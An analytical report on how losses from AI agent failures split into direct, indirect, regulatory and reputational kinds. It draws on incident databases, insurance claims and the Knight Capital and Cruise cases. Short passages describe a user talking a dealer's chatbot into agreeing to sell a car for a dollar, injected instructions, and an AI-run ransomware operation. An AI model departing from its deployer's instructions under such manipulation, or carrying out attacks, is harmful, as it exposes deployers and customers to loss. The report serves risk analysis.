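Le Jeune and colleagues graded severity partly by press coverage, and the reputational label doesn't mean that anyone measured lost trust. A story in major international media made an incident severe, and one in the local or specialist press made it moderate. The lowest grade covers incidents with no immediate effect on the deployer's business or reputation. Only about a fifth of the reputational cases were severe, often because the deployer took the chatbot offline. Across all incidents, 69% led to no change in the system, 19% to a patch and 12% to a shutdown.

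Collecting incidents this way almost guarantees that reputational harm will dominate the sample, because a failure is included only if outsiders find out about it, which is also the condition for reputational loss. Suppose that, out of 1,000 failures, 900 cost the deployer money in private and 100 embarrass it. If journalists or users publicise 1% of the first group and half of the second, the sample contains 9 financial failures and 50 embarrassing ones. Reputational harm then makes up 85% of the sample but only 10% of all failures. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge this bias and warn against treating 68 examples as a quantitative benchmark.

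The systems in the sample also had little ability to cause direct losses, because most of them could only produce text. In one of the severe cases, a user talked the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, into agreeing to sell a car for a dollar. The dealer kept the car but faced some ridicule. With an agent authorized to complete sales, the same manipulation could have caused a direct loss of nearly the car's full price, or a contract dispute. Le Jeune and colleagues found that failures of this type, in which a user gets the system to depart from its instructions, made up about a tenth of incidents but had a higher proportion of moderate and severe consequences. The 87% is therefore probably too high for agents, and the overestimate should grow with the permissions that deployers grant.

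### Cyber-insurance claims

Insurance claims data include a loss if a policy covers it, it exceeds the deductible and the company files a claim, whether or not the loss becomes public. *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026), by the insurer Resilience, summarises claims from January 2024 to June 2026 by the mid-size and large companies it covers. These companies have an average annual revenue of $2.04 billion, according to Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026).

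In the first half of 2026, Resilience traced no losses to attacks specific to AI, such as planting instructions in text a model reads, exploiting the model itself or misusing an agent. Extortion, mostly through ransomware, made up 73% of losses but only 5.8% of claims. The average claim cost about $470,000. If that average covers the same claims, extortion claims averaged about $5.9 million and other claims about $135,000.

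Extortion is a cause of loss, though, and a single attack can produce all four kinds. The ransom and the repairs are direct losses, and sales lost while the systems are down are indirect. Customers whose data the attackers stole may sue, and others may leave when they read about the attack. The 73% figure is therefore very useful for deciding what to prevent, but it gives little indication of which kind of loss is largest.

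Resilience also reports that phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud caused 85.3% of losses. This overlaps with the 73% figure because it groups losses by how the attackers got in rather than by what they did afterwards. The remaining losses came from known software vulnerabilities (7.0%), weak governance of access and payments (5.4%) and vendors (2.3%).

Phishing and similar deception caused only 17.7% of losses in the first half of 2024. Resilience's own figures suggest that the share has risen since then entirely because a few huge vendor losses disappeared, though Resilience links the rise to AI, which makes such attacks more convincing. In early 2024, vendors accounted for 81.5% of losses because of events such as the attacks on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, and CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers. Excluding vendor incidents, deception's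 share of losses fell from about 96% in 2024 to 87% in 2026. Losses from deception may still have grown in dollars, but percentages can't show that.

Heavy-tailed losses make the ranking unstable. Resilience reported vendors as its largest source of loss in mid-2024 and deceived employees two years later. Extortion's position looks more stable, at between 65% and 75% of Resilience's losses since 2024. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) gives a similar figure for a different portfolio, attributing about 60% of the value of claims above €1 million in the first half of 2025 to ransomware.

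The growth in the number of claims is in legal disputes. Claims that a company had wrongly collected people's data rose from 7.3% to 16.7% of Resilience's claims in a year. These are regulatory losses, and a deployer could face one if its agent records customer conversations without permission.

### What zero claims can and can't rule out

Resilience found no AI-specific losses, but that finding covers only attacks and leaves out agents that fail without an attacker. If a shop's refund agent misreads a delivery code and overpays customers for a weekend, the shop may have no claim under a cyber policy. For many companies of the size Resilience insures, a loss like that would also fall within the deductible.

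Six months without a loss is also weak evidence about rare events. If 1,000 manufacturers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of sending $50 million to a fraudster, their insurer should expect half a loss over six months and would have about a 61% chance of seeing none. At the usual 95% confidence level, six months without a loss in a portfolio that size rules out only rates above about 0.6% a year per manufacturer. That is reassuring about an ordinary deployer's expected loss, but it is almost no evidence about how much damage an agent could do.

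Resilience doesn't expect the figure to stay at zero. It points to a ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig documented in July 2026, in which an AI system carried out every stage without a human operator and corrected a failed step in 31 seconds. An attacker's agent like this one mainly affects deployers by making an attack more likely and leaving less time to stop it.

### Losses under other labels

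Allianz, one of the largest insurers of businesses, published a report on AI claims in November 2026. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes its four categories, which sort losses by the part that AI played:

| Allianz's category | AI's part in the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AI loss | Main cause | The retailer's agent lists a $900 laptop at $9 |
| AI-related loss | A factor in a wider problem | Shareholders sue because executives exaggerated what the company's AI could do |
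| AI-accelerated loss | Helps a criminal | A cloned voice persuades an employee to send money |
| AI-dependency loss | Didn't cause the event, but made it last longer or cost more | A system fails, and nobody on the staff can still do the job by hand |

Allianz's "direct AI loss" category includes more than direct loss. The mispriced laptop belongs in it whether the retailer counts the missing revenue, the customers who later stay away or a fine. Allianz's categories would help an insurer decide which policy should pay, but they don't show how the four kinds of loss rank.

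Allianz is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, such as those over vehicle accidents blamed on defective AI safety systems and shareholder suits over misleading statements about AI. It thinks such cases could easily cost the insurance industry around $100 million. Shareholders filed 22 AI-related class actions in the US in 2026 up to August, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and 7 in 2023. These suits concern what executives said or left out about AI, so a deployer can face one even if its agents work perfectly.

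On confirmed claims alone, AI would not be among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers. Allianz calls these claims the tip of the iceberg, and its explanation is credible, though limited. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that insurers file many AI losses under cyber, directors' liability or product liability, and that most can't yet track AI as a cause. Employees also use public AI tools without approval, which leaves no record for claims handlers to find. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" of incidents in which AI probably played a role that nobody can prove.

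But the existence of a grey area doesn't establish how large the hidden losses are. If a criminal used a chatbot to polish a phishing email, the resulting loss would count as AI-accelerated, even if a badly written email would have worked just as well. Better labelling could therefore greatly raise the total for "AI losses" while adding little to the recorded losses from deployers' own agents. Allianz also sells the insurance that companies worried about these losses would buy.

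IT-Online reports that an "AI-enhanced" ransomware attack can cost 1,000 times more if it progresses to data theft and encryption than if the victim contains it early. Allianz Commercial gave the same ratio a year earlier for ransomware in general, so the figure is good evidence for the value of fast detection but not evidence about AI.

Claims data may become less informative before it improves. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in policies that neither mention AI nor price it. Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from those policies. Insurers don't pay for excluded losses, and policyholders may never claim for them, so a low number of AI claims in 2027 could mean that agents cause few losses, that insurers record them under other categories, or that insurers no longer cover them.

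### The nearest things to a full breakdown

To rank the four kinds properly, somebody has to take whole incidents and split the cost of each. The closest example is IBM's annual study of data breaches, for which the Ponemon Institute interviews staff at several hundred affected organisations. The 2025 edition put the average breach at $4.44 million:

| Component | Average cost | Share | Where it belongs among the four kinds |
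|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | $1.47 million | 33% | Direct |
| Lost business | $1.38 million | 31% | Indirect and reputational together |
| Response after the breach | $1.20 million | 27% | Partly direct, partly regulatory |
| Notification | $0.39 million | 9% | Direct |

Detection and notification account for 42% of the total, so direct loss is at least that much. Response costs combine items such as help desks and credit monitoring with legal fees and fines, so regulatory loss is at most 27%. Lost business, which covers both downtime and departing customers, is 31%. Direct loss is therefore the largest kind however one divides the mixed items, though not by a wide margin.

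The IBM shares describe an average breach, and the study leaves out very small and very large ones. The costs of a very large breach could divide quite differently, because exposing a hundred times more people might multiply compensation by a hundred but wouldn't multiply the cost of investigation by as much. The figures are also estimates by the victims' own staff, who can add up consultants' invoices more easily than the business lost when customers leave. For an agent that leaks customer records, the shares are a reasonable first guess at how a moderate loss would divide. They don't suit an agent that pays the wrong people, because the payment itself could exceed every other cost.

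Banks have kept the longest records of operational losses. In a 2008 Basel Committee exercise, about 120 banks submitted theirs by type of event. Misconduct towards clients, faulty products and improper business practices together accounted for roughly 52% of the money lost but only 18% of the events. Errors in processing and executing transactions accounted for about 25% of the money and 31% of the events. Fraud by outsiders accounted for 8% of the money and 26% of the events.

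An agent's wrong payment would normally count as a processing error, the most frequent type of loss. But an agent that gives thousands of clients unsuitable advice would fall under misconduct, which accounts for most of the money lost. Misconduct losses are largely compensation and penalties, so banks' records suggest that regulatory loss makes up most of the total. However, the data are old, and they exclude reputational loss by definition, so they can't be used to compare it with other kinds of loss.

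Evidence on the size of indirect loss comes mostly from business-interruption insurance, which replaces income that a company loses while it can't operate. Allianz Commercial analysed almost 8,000 such claims from the past five years, worth almost €7 billion in total, or around €875,000 each. Probably few, if any, involved an AI agent. Interruptions serious enough to produce a claim are expensive on average, but Resilience's portfolio had no interruption claims in the first half of 2026.

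### Fewer incidents per use

Trout and colleagues tried to find out whether AI is becoming more reliable by comparing failures with use, much as road safety is measured in deaths per mile driven. Nobody records all AI failures or all AI use, so they built an index of each for 2023 to 2025. The indices cover generative AI in general, not only agents.

The incident index averages four series. One counts reports in the AI Incident Database, one counts lawsuits, and the other two combine disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic, such as moderation actions, banned accounts and reports of child-abuse material. The usage index averages the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts twice. Each series with data for 2023 is scaled to equal 1 in that year.

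By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, which means growth of about 100% and 350% a year. Dividing one by the other gives

3.77 / 19.26 ≈ 0.196

so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The direction doesn't depend on any single series. With one series removed, the ratio in 2025 lies between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. With two removed it still falls in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception leaves only the companies' own disclosures in the incident index, and these have very little data for 2023.

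Trout and colleagues have serious doubts about their own measure. Three yearly data points can't establish a statistical trend. The incident index combines actual harm, misuse that companies prevented and allegations in lawsuits. Most of the usage data comes from consumers, while businesses have reasons to keep quiet about failures. Journalists may also stop reporting ordinary failures as AI becomes routine, and Trout and colleagues suspect that this growing underreporting outweighs the extra attention AI receives. If so, the true rate has fallen by less than 80%.

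Their only comparison within a single company supports that suspicion. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. Higher spending on detection could explain part of the gap between 12% and 80%, because it would uncover more violations. Still, a modest to large decline is a fairer summary than 80%.

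Even if the incident rate has really declined, losses may not have. If incidents per use have fallen to 0.196 of their old level, the expected loss per use has fallen unless the average loss per incident has grown more than 5.1-fold, and no one has the data to check whether it has. The total number of incidents has nearly quadrupled, and damage potential doesn't depend on the rate.

### Are the largest losses growing?

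Trout and colleagues think the worst cases are becoming more severe and that recent wrongful-death suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

Some increase would follow from the numbers alone, because a larger sample usually contains a larger maximum. For a heavy-tailed loss, the typical maximum among n incidents grows roughly in proportion to

n^(1/α)

where a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.5, an illustrative value, then 3.77 times as many incidents produce a largest loss about 2.4 times as big, without any single incident having become more dangerous.

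The amounts in the court cases grew far more than that, from the few hundred dollars a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay to the more than $100 million Wolf River is claiming. But an award and a claim aren't comparable, and lawyers have more reason to sue now that the defendants are so rich. The cases are also too few to show a trend in severity. Agents' wider permissions are a better reason to expect larger losses. Air Canada's chatbot could only give wrong advice, while many agents can now make payments, delete data and trade, so their worst failures should cost more even if they fail less often.

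### What companies fear, and a vendor's count

Surveys rank the risks differently again. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a February 2025 poll of 600 people who influence insurance purchases, 100 in each of the six largest insurance markets. More than half wanted cover for cybersecurity risks from generative AI. Liability to customers and suppliers came next, then disruption to their own operations, with reputational risk well down the list.

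That is nearly the reverse of RealHarm's order, but the poll asked what companies want to insure. A buyer who worries about reputation may still not ask for cover against its loss, because an insurer can't easily price lost trust or restore it. All respondents already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the previous three years, so the results leave out companies that had avoided the technology because of its risks.

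In the same poll, about 35% of respondents named inaccurate or misleading information as a failure they had "experienced or heard about", and 30% named trouble connecting AI to existing systems. These figures aren't failure rates, since many respondents could have heard about the same incident. The poll also found that over 60% of firms with more than 50 employees believed their current policies already covered generative AI. Some of those firms are probably wrong, because insurers are now adding exclusions.

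Allianz shows the widest gap between concern about AI and actual claims. In Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (2026), a survey of 3,338 respondents in 97 countries, AI ranks second among business risks, behind cyber incidents and ahead of business interruption. It ranked tenth a year earlier. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed its members in mid-2025 because the market had no claims data on AI. Nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but a separate Deloitte survey, cited by Trout and colleagues, found that only one business in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

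Cyera's collection of agent incidents is the most relevant source here, because it covers damage that agents themselves did. Dividing its 19 incidents of financial harm by its 7,246 records doesn't show what share of failures caused financial harm, because 7,246 is the number of records Halamish and Tokarev searched, not the number of failures they found. Like RealHarm, the collection depends on incidents being publicized, and it comes from a security vendor.

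None of these sources gives a maximum loss for a particular use case, but a deployer can estimate its mix of losses from the closest one. RealHarm fits an agent that only talks to the public, IBM's study fits one that handles personal data, and the Basel Committee's figures fit one that processes payments or advises clients at a bank.

| Source | Sample | Largest kind of loss | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
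| Le Jeune and colleagues | 68 public chatbot failures, from over 700 incidents | Reputational, 87% of incidents | Only public failures of text systems, with one label each |
| Halamish and Tokarev | 7,246 public records | No ranking in money; 19 incidents of financial harm | Only public cases, from a company that sells data security |
| Resilience | Cyber claims from its mid-size and large customers | Extortion, 73% of money, with no split into the four kinds | Only losses that a cyber policy covers |
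| IT-Online, on Allianz's report | Confirmed AI claims in business insurance | No ranking; examples are vehicle accidents and shareholder suits | Many AI losses sit under other labels |
| IBM | Several hundred organisations with data breaches | Direct, at least 42% of money | Estimates by the victims' staff; no very large breaches |
| Basel Committee | Loss records of about 120 banks in 2008 | Misconduct towards clients, about 52% of money, largely regulatory loss | Old, and excludes reputational loss |
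| Trout and colleagues | Four series on incidents and five on usage, 2023 to 2025 | None; measures frequency only | Mixes harm, prevented misuse and allegations |
| Jia and colleagues | 600 insurance buyers in six markets | Cybersecurity, as a fear and not a measured loss | Only companies that use generative AI and buy insurance |

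## How the four kinds of loss interact, and whether they can be added

The sources that rank the four kinds of loss count each kind separately. In a single failure, though, one kind often causes or replaces another, and the deployer's behaviour affects which of these happens.

### How one loss leads to another

Suppose an agent at the booking company wrongly cancels 10,000 reservations before a holiday weekend. Customers lose $400 each, or $4 million in total, and the repair costs the company $500,000.

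If the company tells its customers at once and pays them back, the $4 million is a direct loss, because voluntary refunds count as direct. The customers then have little left to sue for, and few people leave because of the news. If the company blames the hotels instead, its direct loss is only the $500,000 repair. But suppose a journalist then traces the cancellations to the agent. The customers sue and win the same $4 million, the consumer authority adds a $3 million fine, and many people who would have forgiven a mistake leave because the company lied.

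| Loss, in millions of dollars | Company pays at once | Company hides the cause and a journalist finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Indirect | 1 | 1 |
| Regulatory | 0.5 | 7 |
| Reputational | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 13.5 |

With these invented figures, hiding the cause costs the company only $1.5 million if nobody finds out. Concealment is cheaper on average than disclosure if the chance of discovery is below about 46%, which may help explain why companies try it. If the company is found out, however, concealment costs almost twice as much as disclosure.

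Publicity tends to increase the regulatory loss. Customers who read about a failure realise that others had the same problem, lawyers look for claimants, and politicians ask the regulator what it is doing. A penalty can also create the publicity. In the UK cases that Armour and colleagues studied, investors usually learned of the misconduct and the fine on the same day. A small fine can therefore lead to a large reputational loss, and to claims from people who had not known they were wronged.

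Quick compensation can cost a company more than it saves. Claimants can quote an early admission in court, and a company that explains a fault before understanding it may have to correct its account, which looks like concealment.

The four kinds of loss usually appear in a rough order. Direct loss comes within minutes or hours, and indirect loss follows within hours or days as customers find that something doesn't work. Reputational loss starts when the incident becomes public and can last for months. Fines and court awards normally come last, often more than a year later, although a regulator can suspend a permit within weeks. A deployer that totals its losses three months after the incident will therefore count most of the direct loss and perhaps none of the fines.

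### Knight Capital: a large direct loss and a small fine

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 involved conventional trading software, not AI. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new code on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. The old code on that server kept sending orders without checking how many shares it had already bought or sold.

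The system turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too. The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop an order.

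Published figures for the loss differ because the first was an estimate. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012) quotes a filing from the following week that estimated the loss at about $440 million. In its results that October, Knight Capital Group (2012) reported trading losses of $457.6 million and professional fees of $3.5 million, so the direct loss was $461.1 million.

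The regulatory loss was much smaller. The SEC (2013) announced the $12 million penalty more than 14 months after the failure, in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. Knight also had to pay for an independent consultant.

Some customers stopped sending Knight their orders. Gandel (2012), in *Trading plummets at Knight Capital*, reports that volume on Knight Match, a trading system popular with high-frequency traders, fell 44% in August. The TRADE (2012) reports that Knight's market-making business handled $19.4 billion of shares in September, 55.3% more than in August, which implies about $12.5 billion for August. Both dollar figures are evidently daily averages.

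Knight's trading volumes for August and September allow a rough estimate of the business it lost. Knight earned 1.04 cents for every $100 of US shares traded, excluding the faulty trades. If August would otherwise have matched September, the shortfall was about $6.9 billion a day over 23 trading days, which cost Knight about $16.5 million in revenue. The estimate covers one business line, and September may itself have been below normal. Even so, the lost business looks small next to the direct loss. Knight said in its filing that the faulty orders had not harmed its clients, which may be why many returned quickly. This would fit the UK evidence that a company's share price reacts mainly when the company has harmed its own customers.

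Most of this $16.5 million is probably reputational loss. The broker TD Ameritrade resumed its orders "after considerable review and discussion", according to a news story from that week reposted on the website Equipo Nizkor. A client that needs a review before it returns has reacted to news of the failure and doubts about Knight's solvency, not just to the interruption in service.

Knight also wrote down $143 million of assets that quarter, and the Associated Press (2012) said the charge reflected a weaker brand and competitive position. Knight's accounts give less support for this reading. About $131 million was mostly for its bond-trading and Astor asset-management businesses, and the rest was for a unit that makes markets on the New York Stock Exchange. A write-down is an estimate of profits that a business will no longer earn, so adding it to a forecast of those lost profits would count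 them twice.

The most expensive consequence for shareholders was the dilution of their ownership, which fits none of the four kinds well. The loss used up so much of Knight's capital that its auditor, in a report published by Knight Capital Group, expressed substantial doubt that the firm could stay in business. Knight then raised $400 million from investors, who received the right to buy about 267 million new shares at $1.50 each. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q Quarterly Report* (2012) lists 97.8 million existing shares, so the new investors could own about 73% of the firm. In July 2013 Knight merged with a competitor, GETCO.

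This cost fell on the people who already owned Knight, while the firm itself received the $400 million. It arose only because the direct loss exceeded what Knight could absorb. A direct loss a tenth of the size would probably have caused no dilution, because Knight would not have needed a rescue.

### Cruise: one injury and the end of a business

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company, and its cars drove themselves using AI. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian too, stopped, and tried to pull over. According to an order by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), it travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour with the pedestrian underneath.

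Cruise called the commission the next day and said only that the car had stopped immediately. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* found that Cruise had also failed to disclose the pullover manoeuvre at a meeting with the department. The department was concerned because the manoeuvre may have injured the pedestrian further and the omission made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe.

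On 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and test without a driver, with no date for their return (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*). Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. It laid off 900 of its 3,800 employees in December, according to CBT News, and dismissed nine executives over the crash, according to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*.

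The fines were modest, about $2.1 million in total. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000, and the CPUC asked in a ruling why it shouldn't pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full story. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise agreed to the higher amount, the most the commission could impose. Later in 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to the US road-safety regulator for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024) puts the settlement with the pedestrian at $8 million.

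In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. It had spent most of that before the October 2023 crash and would not have got it back if the crash had never happened, so the sum is not the cost of the crash, though it is often presented that way. The loss is what the business was worth just before the crash, which nobody has published, minus the value of whatever General Motors could still use. General Motors gave the cost of expansion and growing competition as reasons for closing the business, so it might have closed it even without the crash.

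| Kind of loss | Knight Capital | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $461.1 million | Recall, repairs and internal investigation; no published total |
| Indirect | A small part of the $16.5 million in lost revenue | Fares lost where Cruise stopped voluntarily; no published total |
| Regulatory | $12 million and a consultant's fees | $2.1 million in fines, a reported $8 million settlement and the loss of its California permits |
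| Reputational | Most of the $16.5 million in lost revenue | Any part of General Motors' withdrawal that came from lost trust |

For Cruise, the permit suspension and the loss of trust are hard to separate. Without its permits, the company could not show that its cars had improved, which made it harder to regain the trust of regulators and its owner. Cruise's omission in what it told the authorities probably made both losses worse. The human driver shared the blame for the injury, but Cruise alone decided what to tell the authorities.

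Knight's case resembles that of a payments or trading agent, which can lose more than its deployer's capital before anyone reacts. Cruise's is closer to that of an agent in a licensed field such as medicine or lending, where the deployer could lose its licence. A retailer faces little risk of that kind from an agent that answers questions about parcels, because it needs no licence for that work.

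### Counting the same money twice

A fall in the share price already reflects expected fines and lost sales, so an analyst who adds them to the fall counts them twice. For the travel company, whose value fell by $60 million, the correction looks like this:

| Item, in millions of dollars | Counted twice | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 20 | 20 |
| Lost bookings | 5 | 5 |
| Expected fine | 15 | 15 |
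| Reputational loss | 60, the whole fall | 20, what remains of the fall |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The corrected total equals the fall in value, as it should if investors have judged every item correctly. An analyst can use either the fall in value or the sum of the four parts, but not a mixture of the two.

The corrected total understates the damage potential because the $15 million is an average, which might represent a 30% chance of a $50 million fine. For a severe but plausible case, the analyst should replace the $15 million with $50 million, which raises the total to $95 million. If the regulator does impose the $50 million fine, the company's value should fall by another $35 million that day, since investors had already allowed for $15 million. None of this second fall is reputational loss, but an event study that covered only the day of the fine, without subtracting the fine, would count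 it as such.

Knight's share price shows how unstable the remainder can be. According to the story that Equipo Nizkor reposted, the shares closed at $10.33 the day before the failure and at $4.05 that Friday, after rising 57% that day. With 97.8 million shares, the fall to Friday was about $614 million, and subtracting the $461 million direct loss leaves $153 million. Using Thursday's price of about $2.58 instead leaves almost $300 million. Customers' trust in Knight is unlikely to have changed that much overnight, and investors were mostly guessing whether the firm would survive.

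### Adding worst cases

In the booking company's example, the worst direct loss is $4.5 million, the worst indirect loss $1 million, the worst regulatory loss $7 million and the worst reputational loss $5 million. These add up to $17.5 million, but neither course of events costs more than $13.5 million. The sum is too high because it includes paying the same customers twice, once voluntarily and once by court order.

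The reliable method is to follow one scenario at a time, add the four losses within it, and then take the scenario with the largest total. If D, I, R and P are the direct, indirect, regulatory and reputational losses in scenario s, then

max over s of [D(s) + I(s) + R(s) + P(s)] ≤ max D + max I + max R + max P

The worst total loss equals the sum of the worst losses of each kind only if a single scenario is the worst for all four. This is sometimes true, or nearly true. For example, an agent that leaks medical records could cause the largest repair bill, the longest shutdown, the biggest fine and the worst publicity at once, in which case the simple sum is about right.

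Treating the four kinds as independent causes the opposite error. Suppose each kind has a 1% chance a year of costing a company $10 million. If they are independent, all four happen in the same year once in 100 million years. Now suppose each kind still has a 1% chance, but a direct loss brings each of the other three with it half the time. The chance of losing $40 million in a year is then

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00125

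or one in 800, which is 125,000 times higher. (The calculation assumes that, once the direct loss has happened, the other three don't affect one another.) The kinds of loss depend on one another much as the probability, severity and reach of a harmful action rise together in an attack.

The expected loss is $400,000 a year in both cases, because the average total is the sum of the averages, whether or not the losses are connected. A deployer that budgets only for averages will therefore not notice the connection, but the connection affects the worst case, and so how much capital or insurance the company needs.

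### A model of reputational loss on top of operational loss

Eckert and Gatzert (2016), in *Modeling Operational Risk Incorporating Reputation Risk*, connect two of these kinds explicitly. They start with a standard model of a bank's operational losses, in which events of several types occur at random and each has a random size. Whenever a loss exceeds $1 million, the model adds a reputational loss:

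reputational loss = market value × average abnormal fall for that type of event

The abnormal falls come from an earlier event study of banks in Europe and North America, and leave out the announced loss. Eckert and Gatzert apply them to an illustrative US bank with a market value of $9 billion:

| Type of event | Abnormal fall | Reputational loss per event | Share of yearly operational loss | Share of yearly total loss |
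|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | 3.2% | $290 million | 7.6% | 28.0% |
| External fraud | 2.5% | $227 million | 19.2% | 32.6% |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 1.6% | $146 million | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Clients, products and business practices | 1.0% | $94 million | 67.2% | 32.3% |
| Processing errors | 0.7% | $59 million | 3.7% | 2.3% |

The bank's average operational loss is $3.23 million a year, and its average reputational loss is $20.45 million, more than six times as much. Treatment of clients causes two-thirds of the operational loss but only a third of the total when reputational loss is included, and fraud becomes the larger problem.

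The ratio of six depends on the data used. The average reputational loss drops to $12.94 million with an event window of three days on either side of the news, and to $11.74 million with estimates from US banks alone. The model also leaves out operational losses below $1 million, and including them would raise the operational figure. Reputational loss remains the larger of the two in each of these versions, but a deployer that isn't a bank has little reason to expect the same, because McKinsey found almost no excess fall in value outside finance.

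Eckert and Gatzert's model has two limitations when applied to agents. It excludes system failures, which would cover many agent malfunctions, because there were too few observations. It also produces a reputational loss only after an operational loss of more than $1 million. Most of the public chatbot failures in RealHarm embarrassed the deployer without directly costing it money, so their reputational loss under the model would be zero. The model is more suitable for an agent that moves money.

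The size of the operational loss makes no further difference to the reputational loss, so a $2 million payment to the wrong account and a $200 million one each cost the bank $59 million in reputation. This is partly supported by the event study, which found that losses of $1 million to $10 million damaged reputation about as much as larger ones. But the pattern can't hold for a loss large enough to threaten the firm's survival, as Knight's did.

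A second version of the model makes the share-price reaction random, so that some events do no damage and others do far more than the average. The third version accounts for how well a company handles a crisis. It treats the worst third of share-price reactions as reputational damage and varies the chance that an event causes such damage. If that chance is 50%, the average reputational loss is $40.60 million a year, and if it is 25%, the loss is $10.30 million. Halving the chance removes about three-quarters of the loss because events outside that worst third often do no harm or even raise the share price. Eckert and Gatzert had no data on how far good crisis handling lowers the chance, so the figures show only how much a company would save if it halved it.

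In the first version of their model, adding the separate worst-case losses overstates the combined loss. Only one year in a thousand has an operational loss above $274.5 million, and only one in a thousand has a reputational loss above $466.6 million. These add up to $741.1 million, but only one year in a thousand has a combined loss above $556.2 million. The sum is a third too high because the years with the largest operational losses are mostly not those with the largest reputational losses.

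For milder bad years, adding the separate losses gives too low a total. The operational and reputational losses exceeded in one year in 40 are $32.3 million and $226.7 million, which add up to $259.0 million, but the combined loss exceeded in one year in 40 is $291.8 million. Reputational losses in this version come in fixed steps, one for each type of event, and the one-in-40 mark for reputation alone falls just below the step for internal fraud. A sum of worst cases is never too low if they are true maximums, but it can be if they are quantiles, which insurers and banks often use instead.

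### The argument against a single number

Nagaraj and Lee argue that no single figure can describe an agent's risk. A bank holds capital, a reserve of its own money, against losses on its loans. They say capital works because those losses have three properties that harm from agents lacks.

Losses on mortgages and car loans can be added because both are measured in dollars. A single session with an agent may leak a password, send money to the wrong person and break a compliance rule, and these harms don't share a unit. Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible rate for converting one exposed customer record into dollars. An analyst who picks a rate anyway hides a value judgement in the calculation.

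Capital is also interchangeable, since a dollar covers a dollar of any loss, but an agent's safeguards can't replace one another in this way. Spare hours of human review don't make a deletion reversible, and a backup doesn't stop a leak. The amount of harm a safeguard removes also varies from one unit to the next. In a simulation of a customer-service agent, the first unit of review capacity lowers the 99% quantile of financial loss by $4,056 per session, and the last unit by only $589.

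A financial reserve can cover a lost loan, but it cannot undo harm such as the theft of a dataset, so Nagaraj and Lee rely on prevention.

They therefore propose a set-valued risk measure, which gives a set of safeguard combinations instead of a number. The deployer first sets a separate limit for each type of harm, such as financial loss, data exposure and compliance breaches, and a maximum probability for an irreversible catastrophe. The set then contains every combination of safeguards that keeps the agent within all these limits. For the manufacturer whose agent pays suppliers, the set might include a $100,000 daily cap with weekly checks and a $20,000 daily cap with monthly checks, but no combination that lets the agent edit bank details.

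In the simulation, 53% of the combinations tested were acceptable, and 38% were when the attacker was one and a half times as strong. Below a certain amount of review, no amount of reversibility made the agent acceptable. A single risk score could show that each combination below that threshold fails, but not that adding more reversibility will never help.

### The case for pricing harm anyway

Insurers, courts and analysts who use FAIR put prices on such harm every day. The tribunal in the Air Canada case set compensation for a wrong answer about fares. Cruise and the injured pedestrian reportedly agreed on $8 million, and California law set a penalty of $7,500 a day for withholding information from the commission. FAIR users estimate a dollar range for each of the six forms of loss and then add them. They would accept that these prices are imperfect but reply that a company choosing between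 a better backup and a second reviewer has to compare the two somehow.

The four kinds of loss can mostly be added when estimating damage potential, because the figure counts only the deployer's own losses, which are all amounts of money. The objection that harms come in different units applies mainly to harm that other people bear. Different losses may need different safeguards, but that affects how to reduce them, not whether they can be added. For example, the costs of ten leaked records and a misdirected payment can be added even if different safeguards would have stopped them.

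An irreversible loss can still have a price. Nagaraj and Lee give a payment that nobody can reverse as an example of irreversible harm, but if the payment was $50,000, a reserve of that size covers the deployer's loss. Their conclusion is much stronger when an agent contributes to somebody's death or when the loss exceeds everything the company owns, because no reserve can undo a death and a bankrupt company has no later income with which to recover.

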